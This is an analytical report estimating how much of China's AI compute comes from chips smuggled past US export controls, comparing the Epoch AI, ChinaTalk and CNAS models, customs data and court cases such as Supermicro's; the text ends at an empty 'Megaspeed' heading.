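# The Share of Smuggled Chips in China's AI Compute

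## China's AI compute and how it is measured

China's AI compute is the total computing power of the specialised chips that Chinese companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The companies import some of these chips legally, buy some from Chinese makers, get some from smugglers who evade US export controls, and rent others in data centres abroad. Published estimates put the smuggled share at between a sixth and a third of the compute accumulated by the end of 2025. The estimates differ partly because the number of smuggled chips is uncertain, and partly because estimators include different things in the total.

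The figure of a third comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The figure of a sixth follows from numbers in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Both are estimates, because nobody has published a count. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave no number when senators pressed him in December 2026 on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting them to China.

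### What AI accelerators do

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models require. A model is a very large set of numbers, and using it consists almost entirely of multiplying those numbers by others and adding the results. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so an AI chip can do many thousands of them at once and finish far sooner than an ordinary processor, which does a few at a time.

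Training a model means repeating this arithmetic over a huge amount of text, images or other data and adjusting the numbers a little at each step. Suppose a training run takes 10^25 operations. Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, the H100, can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so a single H100 would take about 160 years. Ten thousand H100s would take about six days at peak rate, and longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the H100's release price as $34,000 and says that frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

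Running a finished model for its users is called inference. Each answer takes much less arithmetic than training did, but the work continues for as long as people use the model. The chips must process the model's parameters again for every few characters of text, for every user. A large model may not fit in one chip's memory, so operators split each copy across several chips and run many copies at once.

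### The H100-equivalent

Chip counts are a poor measure of AI compute because a new accelerator can do more than ten times the work of a weak one. The Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which draws on Epoch AI's data, puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18 percent by number but only about 10 percent by computing power, because China relies more on weaker chips.

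The usual remedy is to convert every chip into H100s. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, rate each chip by its peak dense 8-bit operations per second and divide by the H100's rating. The result is the chip's value in H100-equivalents, or H100e. "Peak" refers to the speed on the specification sheet, which chips rarely sustain in use. "Dense" means that the rating takes no credit for a shortcut, available on some chips, that skips over zeros. For a whole batch, then:

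H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed)

Google's old TPU v3 chip performs 123 trillion such operations a second. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion, so one TPU v3 is worth 0.062 H100e. Three chips that matter more for China convert as follows.

| Chip | What it is | H100e per chip | Chips needed to match 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia's weakened chip for the Chinese market | 0.15 | about 670,000 |
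| Ascend 910C | Huawei's main accelerator in 2025 | 0.77 | about 130,000 |
| B200 | Nvidia chip of the newer Blackwell generation | 2.5 | 40,000 |

The first two factors follow from ChinaTalk's totals, in which 1,495,352 H20s equal 223,658 H100e and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs equal 498,971 H100e. By this measure, about 90,000 B200s provide as much compute as all the H20s that China bought legally.

Figures for smuggled chips are also easy to misread without their unit. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 169,000 chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025, a rise of two thirds. Measured in H100e, the total tripled from 159,000 to 480,000, because smugglers had switched to Blackwell chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips for the two years together. Epoch AI's own estimate for those years is 466,000 chips, which it converts to 663,000 H100e.

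The factor for Huawei's chips is a guess. Huawei has published no 8-bit speed for the 910C, so You and colleagues assume it is about twice the 16-bit speed, or 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations a second. That gives a factor between 0.76 and 0.81. The older 910B comes in several variants, and its factor could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.40.

The H100-equivalent (H100e) calculation leaves out memory, the links between chips and software quality, all of which affect how much useful work a chip does. The H20, for example, is rated at only 0.15 H100e because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed, but it has fast memory, and ChinaTalk judges it arguably better than an H100 at inference. Other measures include the inference index listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* and gigawatts of electrical power, which *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) uses to estimate the restricted chips in China. Epoch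 AI and ChinaTalk both use H100e, which makes their totals comparable.

### Stock and flow

AI compute can be measured as a stock, the total accumulated up to a given date, or as a flow, the amount that arrives in a given period, usually a year. The world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). The flow, measured as computing power sold per quarter, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).

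Growth this fast means that recent purchases make up most of the stock. If each year's flow is 2.5 times the last, the latest year accounts for 1 − 1/2.5, or 60 percent, of everything ever bought. Smuggled compute is even more concentrated in the latest year. By Epoch AI's median estimates, 2025 accounts for over 70 percent of the compute smuggled in 2024 and 2025 combined. (The yearly medians add up to slightly less than the median of 663,000 for both years, which is normal for estimates with a long upper tail.) The smuggled share of the stock at the end of 2025 may therefore be a poor guide to the share a year later.

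These stocks are also running totals of purchases and don't subtract chips that have failed or gone out of service. Chips typically last three to six years, according to You et al., so some of the earliest are probably no longer in use. This has little effect on the smuggled share. China's oldest legal imports in ChinaTalk's tally are mostly Nvidia A100s, and removing all of them, along with the A800s that followed, would raise smuggled chips from about 25 to 26 percent of the compute inside China.

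### Located in China, owned by China, used by China

China's share depends more on which chips are counted as Chinese. About 10 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72 percent in the United States, according to customs-based data that Epoch AI published in October 2026. China's share is lower when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes just over 5 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 to Chinese companies. That figure excludes smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity, and covers only chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei.

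China's share is higher when measured by use. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use 2.8 million H100e at home and abroad, or 14 percent of a world total of 20 million. The three percentages cover different periods and are based on different data, so subtracting one from another does not give the amount of smuggling or renting.

Ownership is the least helpful guide to what a developer can do. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), most frontier AI developers do not own the chips they use. OpenAI, for example, gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. If an American cloud company keeps an accelerator in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, the chip is Chinese only by use. Ownership figures also leave out a smuggled chip in a Shenzhen server room, although it is Chinese by ownership, location and use.

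Two totals are more useful for judging smuggling. In-country compute is all the compute located in mainland China, whatever its origin. Accessible compute also includes what Chinese companies rent or control abroad and use over a network, which is known as remote access. The in-country total is better for judging how well export controls keep chips out of China. The accessible total is better for judging how much compute Chinese developers have to work with, although a company can lose a rented chip more easily than one in its own building.

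### The smuggled share

Let S be smuggled compute, L legally imported compute, D domestically made compute and R compute rented or controlled abroad. Then:

In-country share = S / (S + L + D)

Accessible share = S / (S + L + D + R)

ChinaTalk's median estimates, in H100 equivalents (H100e), are 452,000 for smuggled chips (S), 460,000 for legally imported chips (L), 904,000 for domestic chips (D) and 1,026,000 for overseas compute (R). Smuggled chips therefore make up 25 percent of the 1,816,000 H100e inside China. Including overseas compute raises the total to 2,842,000 and lowers the smuggled share to 16 percent, although the number of smuggled chips is the same.

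Some published fractions are not shares in this sense because they leave smuggled chips out of the total. The smuggling cases that Epoch AI collected from court documents and press reports add up to almost 300,000 H100e. Its report describes this as a quarter of the compute that China imported legally or made itself, which is S / (L + D). If the total also includes the smuggled chips, the fraction is a fifth.

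The same comparison implies that Epoch AI's figure for L and D together is about 1.2 million H100e. Its median for S is 660,000, with a 90% interval (the range it thinks has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value) of 290,000 to 1.6 million. With L and D held at 1.2 million, smuggled chips make up about 19 percent of in-country compute at the low end of that interval and 57 percent at the high end. That range is very wide, even though the share varies less than S does because any increase in S also raises the total.

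Sources also differ in what they include in the other terms. ChinaTalk's D includes about 200,000 H100e from Chinese makers other than Huawei, such as Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon. Epoch AI's ownership figures omit these chips. Without them, ChinaTalk's in-country share would be 28 percent instead of 25 percent.

### What makes a chip smuggled

A chip belongs in S if someone physically moved it into mainland China in breach of US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers those controls. They require a licence to "export, reexport, or transfer (in-country)" certain chips (BIS, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). An export leaves the United States, a reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes the chip's user or purpose within the same foreign country.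 A trader who has never been to the United States therefore still breaks US law by shipping restricted servers from Malaysia to China without a licence.

Whether a chip counts as smuggled depends on when it arrived as well as on its model. The first broad controls on AI chips came on 7 October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened them a year later. The rules for particular Nvidia products have changed several times since. An A100 that reached Shanghai in 2021 was imported legally, but one that arrived without a licence in 2024 was smuggled. A powerful chip in China is not necessarily contraband, because the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China.

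Some breaches of the controls fall outside S. McGuire explains that the 2023 tightening blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. A Chinese firm that uses a Singapore shell company to buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia may well be breaking US law, but the chips never enter China, so they belong in R.

Through 2025, a Chinese company could generally rent restricted chips abroad without breaking US rules, unless the customer or the intended use was itself prohibited. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the new rule. Some of R may now be unlawful, but the Epoch AI and ChinaTalk estimates cover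 the period before the change.

Chinese law does not prohibit selling export-controlled chips inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so a reseller in Shenzhen can look for customers more or less openly. Reporters have found dozens of such sellers and asked them how much they sell.

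## How researchers estimate the volume of smuggled chips

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that about 70 distributors in China were advertising banned Nvidia chips online. Its reporters reached 25 of them. All three public models of the trade use the Journal's count of distributors, because the simplest way to estimate smuggling is to multiply the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Grunewald and Fist (2025) did this for 2024 in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the paper in April 2026.

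All three models are Monte Carlo simulations. A computer repeats one calculation many thousands of times, each time drawing every uncertain input at random from a range the researchers consider plausible. The researchers then report the median and 90% interval of the results.

### Sellers and sales

Grunewald and Fist model two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers outside China, relabel them and ship them in. In the second, cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia order in bulk from server makers and send part of the hardware on to China.

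For the shell-company route the calculation is:

chips per year = number of sellers × chips per seller per month × 12

Grunewald and Fist started from the Journal's figure of 70 sellers and assumed the true number could be half or double that. Some sellers have no real stock or run several storefronts, while others, especially the larger ones, may not advertise. They used a 90% interval of 38 to 150 sellers. For sales, they used a range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month, or 204 to 12,000 a year.

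Each range spans a large multiple, so a suitable midpoint is the geometric mean, the square root of the low end times the high end. The midpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller a year, or about 118,000 chips a year in total. The published median is a little higher, at about 140,000, probably because it also includes some bulk orders. Multiplying the two low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high ends gives 1.8 million. The published 90% interval is narrower, though still wide, at about 20,000 to 800,000, because a random draw seldom lands at the same extreme of both ranges.

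The width of the estimate's range and the size of its median both depend mostly on the assumed sales per seller. From press reports, Grunewald and Fist estimated that sellers averaged about 200 chips a year, which they used as the bottom of their range for sales per seller. At that rate, 75 sellers would sell only 15,000 chips a year. They extended the range upwards because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and sellers who described monthly orders in the hundreds. The increase from 15,000 chips to the median of 140,000 therefore depends on a judgement about how common large orders are.

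Grunewald and Fist also searched the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba and the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao. They found 57 listings for servers with H100s or H200s and 75 for individual cards. Sellers who stated their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to all 132 listings gives roughly 100,000 chips on offer in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and suspect that some listings are fake. Two resellers may also advertise the same servers, and the stock on offer at one moment differs from a year's sales, so the rough match with 140,000 is weak support for that estimate.

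Grunewald and Fist assumed that the cloud route involved one to ten front companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and sending 40 to 99 percent of them to China. Larger orders would attract press attention, and a front that kept too few chips would risk exposure because its data centre would draw little power and need little maintenance. The middle of these ranges gives about 70,000 chips a year. In most simulation draws, the cloud route adds nothing, because they gave only a 20 percent chance that smugglers used it alongside shell companies in 2024. They put 75 percent on shell companies alone and 5 percent on the possibility that the whole framework was wrong.

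The 20 percent figure now looks low. Two alleged schemes, one involving the American server maker Supermicro and the other Megaspeed, account for about 90 percent of the compute in the cases Epoch AI later collected, and both involve bulk orders by companies in Southeast Asia. However, much of that hardware was Blackwell, so it almost certainly shipped in 2025 or later. Grunewald and Fist also note a bias in the other direction, because they looked for ways large-scale smuggling could succeed and so probably underestimated the difficulties.

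Before the current trade began, *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) used the same two routes to forecast how many chips smugglers could move if they tried to do so on a large scale. It forecast 5,500 chips for 2025, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median for 2025 is 280,000 chips, about fifty times the forecast and above the top of its interval. The structure of the calculation barely changed, so nearly all of the difference comes from the inputs.

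### Extending the estimate to 2025

ChinaTalk used the figure of 140,000 H100e for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025, with 200,000 draws. It expected smuggling to grow because Blackwell chips had become available in quantity, the US government's April 2025 restriction of the H20 had cut off the main legal supply of inference chips, and the Financial Times had reported that smugglers brought in at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in about three months. The simulation gave a median of 312,000 H100e for 2025, with a 90% interval of 176,000 to 565,000. Adding the 2024 figure gives the total of 452,000 H100e.

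Shortly before publication, ChinaTalk's simulation gave a median of 240,000 for 2025. US prosecutors then charged several people connected with Supermicro over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers. ChinaTalk raised the simulation's lower bound to account for the case, and the median rose by 30 percent.

The model is supposed to allow for smuggling that nobody has detected yet. If that allowance is about right, discovering one large scheme should mostly move compute from the undetected part of the total to the detected part, with little change in the total. A 30 percent jump in the estimate means either that the earlier simulation gave too little weight to large hidden schemes or that the later one counts Supermicro on top of an allowance that already covered it. The first explanation seems more likely, because Epoch AI values the alleged Supermicro diversion at about 141,000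 H100e, more than half of ChinaTalk's earlier median for all of 2025. If so, the next large discovery could raise the estimate again. ChinaTalk warns that new data can change its estimate wildly.

Given this sensitivity, the interval for 2025 looks too narrow. Its upper bound is only 3.2 times its lower bound, compared with about 45 times for 2024, even though the evidence for the two years is similar in kind.

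ChinaTalk gives a 90% interval of 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e for both years together. These figures are the sums of the yearly low ends (17,500 and 176,000) and the yearly high ends (780,000 and 565,000). Adding the ends is correct only if the errors in the two years always go in the same direction and by a corresponding amount. Otherwise, an overestimate in one year sometimes offsets an underestimate in the other, and the true 90% interval is narrower.

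ChinaTalk also counted the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 as 140,000 H100e, reasoning that smugglers would mostly choose H100s and H200s. Grunewald and Fist assumed that about a third were A100s, each worth about 0.32 H100e. Epoch AI converts their estimate to 103,000 H100e. Using that figure would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000 H100e.

### Diversion: counting what leaves the supply chain

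Epoch AI estimates the volume of smuggled chips in two ways, one based on diversion and the other on resale. Diversion happens when a chip leaves the lawful supply chain for a smuggling route. Resale happens when someone sells or passes the chip to its user inside China. If resale includes purchases that a Chinese company makes through its own shell company, every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the two estimates should be roughly equal.

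The estimate of diverted chips starts from Epoch AI's list of alleged cases, which excludes attempts known to have failed. The cases total about 157,000 chips, with computing power equivalent to about 282,000 H100s (H100e). The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 H100e, the Megaspeed case for about 111,000, and the other ten cases for about 30,000 combined.

Epoch AI then adjusts the list in both directions. It reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and increases it to cover cases that nobody has found:

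diverted compute = alleged compute × share that is real and arrived ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI's reductions differ by case. For Supermicro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China. For Megaspeed, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of 50,000 chips did, because the only evidence is that an audit could not find them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, assuming a median accuracy of 80 percent.

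The detection rate is the share of all smuggled compute that has been discovered. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent. Its main text gives a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent, while a note puts the upper end at 60 percent. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew on detection rates for other offences, about 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. It considers fraud a better comparison than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments, whereas a drug seizure stops only one shipment.

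A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the detection rate. Using the middle of each range, three quarters of Supermicro's 141,000 H100e, half of Megaspeed's 111,000 and all of the remaining 30,000 add up to about 191,000. Applying an 80 percent accuracy rate leaves 153,000 H100e of detected smuggling that reached China. Dividing that figure by the detection rate gives the total.

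| Detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) | Of which undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 1,377,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 | 459,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 | 102,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 38,000 |

Raising the rate from 10 to 80 percent cuts the estimated total to an eighth, although the known cases stay the same. The full simulation has a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, close to the range in the table. Lowering the rate from 25 to 10 percent adds about 920,000 H100e, while raising it from 25 to 80 percent removes only about 420,000. This asymmetry gives the distribution its long upper tail.

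Applying a single detection rate to all cases is crude. Two schemes make up nearly all of the detected compute, so a rate of 25 percent implies that for each of them, three times as much compute went undetected. Large schemes are probably easier to notice than small ones, since they involve more people, more money and more missing servers. If so, the detection rate for large schemes should be higher and the estimated total lower. But some schemes from 2025 were probably still under investigation when Epoch AI compiled its list. Epoch AI notes that the public charges in the Supermicro case came long after the US government put a hold on shipments to the company's customer.

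### Resale: counting what reaches the market

Epoch AI's resale estimate follows Grunewald and Fist closely. It uses their range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and widens it to 20 to 200 for 2025, because fewer reporters counted sellers that year and the market could have grown or shrunk. Annual sales per seller again range from 204 to 12,000 chips. During the H20 ban, from April to July 2025, Epoch AI allows a few sellers to reach an annual rate of 40,000 chips to account for dealers like Gate of the Era, which the Financial Times linked to almost $400 million in sales during that period.

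Epoch AI gives each seller its own random volume and also applies a random market-wide factor to all sellers. This is a compromise between drawing one average volume for every seller, which makes the total vary unrealistically widely, and drawing each seller's volume separately, which lets the highs and lows cancel until the total hardly varies. Epoch AI also splits 2025 into periods before, during and after the ban, and separate draws for each period would partly cancel in the same way. A shared factor for the whole year, between about 0.6 and 1.65 in two thirds of draws, keeps the uncertainty for 2025 in proportion to that for 2024.

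Some chips never pass through this market because the final user arranges the import. Epoch AI assumes that brokers and dealers handle 82 percent of the trade, with a 90 percent interval of 57 to 96 percent. It bases this on the open market in China and on the known diversion cases, all of which went through middlemen. Dividing the market total by 82 percent raises it by about a fifth. Journalists are much more likely to find a dealer who wants customers than a company that buys for itself, so the known cases may overstate the middlemen's share.

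The resale-side estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is high because the estimate multiplies two uncertain numbers, the number of sellers and the volume per seller, and some draws have high values for both.

### Why the blend is higher than expected

Epoch AI combines its two estimates, 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, into a final median of 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It gives more weight to the lower estimate, which is based on diversion, because indictments contain specific quantities. That weighting should put the result below the midpoint of 615,000, but the published median is above it.

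The reason is that Epoch AI averages individual draws from each side and then takes the median. Suppose each side could produce only three equally likely values: 300,000, 600,000 and 1.2 million. The median of each side is 600,000. Averaging one draw from each side gives nine equally likely pairs, and the median of their averages is 750,000. It is higher because 1.2 million is further from 600,000 than 300,000 is, so a high draw raises the average more than a low draw reduces it. The interval also narrows, because extreme averages are rarer than extreme draws. Each side produces 1.2 million one time in three, but both sides produce it together in only one pair out of nine.

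The same applies to Epoch AI's figures. Treating each side as a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve) and giving diversion 60 percent of the weight yields a median of about 660,000 H100e and an interval of roughly 290,000 to 1.5 million, very close to the published result. Averaging the logarithms of the same draws would lower the median to about 590,000. About 70,000 H100e of the headline figure therefore comes from the choice of average, not from evidence about smuggling.

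The narrower interval is harder to defend than the higher median. Averaging makes sense when two measurements of the same thing have independent errors, which partly cancel. If one side is badly wrong and nobody knows which, drawing from either side at random would be better, as Grunewald and Fist do with their routes. The median would then lie between 530,000 and 700,000, and the interval would stay about as wide as each side's own.

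### The mix of chips

Epoch AI's totals are higher than the earlier totals in both chips and H100e, and the gap is about twice as large in H100e. The medians below come from Epoch AI's own comparison.

| Year and unit | Earlier model | Epoch AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (Grunewald and Fist) | 169,000 | +24% |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (Grunewald and Fist) | 159,000 | +54% |
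| 2025, chips | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 | +30% |
| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 | +54% |

The estimates also differ because they assume different mixes of smuggled chips. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that about 83 percent belonged to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and that most of the rest were older A100s. Grunewald and Fist assumed about 67 percent Hopper. For 2025, the estimates depend on the split between Hopper chips, which count as about 1 H100 equivalent (H100e) each, and Blackwell chips, which count as about 2.5. Epoch AI assumes a roughly even split. ChinaTalk's totals average 1.44 H100e per chip, which implies that about 30 percent were Blackwells.

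The evidence for an even split is reasonable but limited. The Financial Times described the Blackwell B200 as the most sought-after and most widely available chip on the Chinese market in mid-2025. Epoch AI assigns B200s half of the Supermicro chips and 80 percent of the missing Megaspeed chips. The Megaspeed figure matters a good deal because it makes 50,000 chips equivalent to 111,000 H100s. Whether those chips went to China at all is disputed.

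A later allegation suggests an older mix of chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion*, a Megaspeed executive allegedly helped move 240,000 banned chips into China, most of them H100s and H200s. If all were Hopper chips, they would equal about 240,000 H100e, compared with 420,000 if half were Blackwells. However, the reported dealings took place over about three years, and Blackwells were not available for much of that time.

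### New evidence since April 2026

Epoch AI does not appear to have revised its April estimate. Its *Geopolitics of AI* list, which includes work from September 2026, still gives the April figures. New claims have appeared since April, but they conflict with one another.

The alleged 240,000 chips outnumber the 157,000 in Epoch AI's whole list of cases. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, attributes the allegation to two people who know the executive and says that the overlap with Megaspeed's purchases is unclear. If the chips were all Hoppers and none overlapped with a known case, adding them to the simplified calculation above, with the same 80 percent accuracy and 25 percent detection rate, would raise the total from 612,000 to about 1.38 million H100e. But the total could equally stay at 612,000 if the detection rate were 56 percent,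 and the model can't be used to determine which is right. ChinaTalk ran into the same problem with Supermicro, on a smaller scale.

According to Grunewald, Nvidia now says it has identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses. If none of them went to China, the simplified total falls from 612,000 to about 434,000 H100e. But Nvidia has not said how many chips it found at the extra warehouses, and two of the eight data centre operators it claimed to have visited told reporters that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Epoch AI's original assumption that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips went to China still seems about right.

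The highest new figure comes from Nanos and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, who estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Grunewald's power figure for the Supermicro case allows a rough conversion to a number of chips. The servers in that case, which held about 80,000 chips by Epoch AI's count, would have needed over 100 megawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would supply up to 1.2 million chips, or about 2.1 million H100e if the mix of chips were the same. That is well above the top of Epoch AI's interval, but the comparison is loose. The SemiAnalysis figure may include chips that arrived in 2026 and chips that were legal when China imported them, such as the H20s, which alone would account for a large part of it.

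### How independent the models are

The estimates with medians of 452,000 and 660,000 H100e share much of their evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent studies would be. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure directly from Grunewald and Fist and modelled its 2025 simulation on theirs. Epoch AI used their ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and for the sales of each seller. An error in the typical seller's volume, the weakest input in the 2024 model, would therefore shift all three totals in the same direction. Epoch AI also received comments from Grunewald, Fist and ChinaTalk's analyst, which is good practice but makes the teams less likely to reach very different answers.

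The diversion estimate is Epoch AI's main addition. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for about nine tenths of the compute allegedly diverted, and Grunewald and Fist's ranges use neither case. Epoch AI's list also includes the three large orders that helped set the top of Grunewald and Fist's sales range, but they add only about 9,000 H100e. Because this overlap is so small, the rough agreement between the diversion estimate of 530,000 H100e and the resale estimate of 700,000 H100e is some evidence for both.

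The agreement between the diversion and resale estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because any detection rate between 10 and 80 percent would have been defensible. With rates in that range, the diversion total could have matched any resale figure from about 190,000 to 1.5 million H100e. Epoch AI already knew the earlier estimates when it chose 25 percent, based on detection rates for tax evasion and fraud. The agreement would be hard to explain if the true total were only 20,000 H100e, but it doesn't help determine whether the total is closer to 400,000 or 900,000.

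Customs records come closest to a better test, which would not depend on seller counts or a guess about undetected cases. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded about $3 billion more in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 than Malaysia recorded in exports to China.

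## What court cases and trade records show

### The Malaysian trade gap

Juniewicz found a gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records of the same trade. For 2024 and 2025 together, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If both countries had counted the same goods in the same way, the two figures would be nearly equal.

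Smuggling could produce a gap like this because only the exporter has a reason to lie. The Chinese buyer of a restricted server breaks no Chinese law and can declare it accurately, but the Malaysian seller needs to hide it, especially since Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of US-origin AI chips in 2025. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers declared as "computer components" at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another shipment, listed as electric components. Both were bound for elsewhere in Asia. If they had got through, Malaysia would have recorded exports of components, while an honest importer would have declared servers.

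Comparing the $3.2 billion difference with the modelled totals requires a price per H100e to convert the dollars into compute. Epoch AI's list gives both a dollar value and an H100e figure for several cases, and the implied price varies with the type of chip and the point of sale.

| Price per H100e | Basis | $3.2 billion in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Manufacturer's price, mostly Blackwell (Megaspeed) | 213,000 |
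| $18,000 | Manufacturer's price, half Blackwell (Supermicro) | 178,000 |
| $25,000 | Manufacturer's price, H100s only | 128,000 |
| $50,000 | Price quoted by dealers selling to Chinese buyers | 64,000 |

At $18,000 per H100-equivalent (H100e), a price that suits the mix of chips in 2025, the gap represents about 180,000 H100e, or a little over a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000. If importers declared the dealers' price to Chinese customs, the gap represents about 60,000 H100e.

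Some of the gap may have causes other than smuggling. Countries usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next. If a factory in Malaysia sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, who resells it to Shanghai, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. TrendForce (2025) reports that Supermicro's new plant in Johor, Malaysia, began shipping at the end of 2024, with a capacity of up to 5,000 racks a month, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn also assembles racks in Johor. Many of the servers made in Malaysia contain no restricted chips. Freight and insurance, which importers usually include in the declared value and exporters leave out, would explain only a few percent.

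Customs categories are also too broad to isolate AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* notes that heading 8471 covers everything from cheap laptops to Nvidia's most expensive AI systems. A narrower category for servers excludes the laptops but still doesn't separate servers full of B200s from ordinary business servers. Juniewicz accordingly calls the pattern "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggling, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

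The comparison also covers only one route, so it misses chips that went through Thailand or Vietnam. It doesn't count chips that the Chinese importer misdeclared or brought in without declaring.

### Supermicro

In the largest known case, the servers went mainly through Thailand. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, including co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers (Freifeld 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The indictment does not name the buyer, but according to Grunewald, it was reportedly OBON, a Bangkok firm.

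The $2.5 billion is the value of what the Thai firm received. Prosecutors expressly allege that $510 million worth of servers reached China, all in April and May 2025. At the average price in this case, that is about 29,000 H100e, out of 141,000 for the full $2.5 billion. They also allege that the firm could not have stored or used so many servers and that "most" of those it ordered for the defendants went on to China through brokers. This is plausible because the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, and Grunewald puts Thailand's entire data centre capacity at a few hundred megawatts. Epoch AI's assumption that between half and all of the hardware reached China therefore seems fair, though the wording of the indictment fits the lower part of that range better.

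One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to three conspiracy counts and one count of obstruction of justice. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that the court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. Supermicro was not a defendant when Gerut (2026) reviewed the case in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*.

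Sun's plea makes it much harder to deny that there was a scheme, but it doesn't establish how many servers arrived, and it proves nothing against Liaw. At most, the plea probably justifies dropping the 20 percent discount for inaccurate reporting for Supermicro alone, which would raise the total in the earlier simplified calculation from 612,000 to about 697,000 H100e.

Patel also describes surveillance footage that allegedly shows Sun and a co-conspirator using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers, which they then put on dummy servers to fool inspectors. This matters for other cases because an inspector who counts boxes and reads labels could find everything in order after the real servers had gone.

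### Megaspeed

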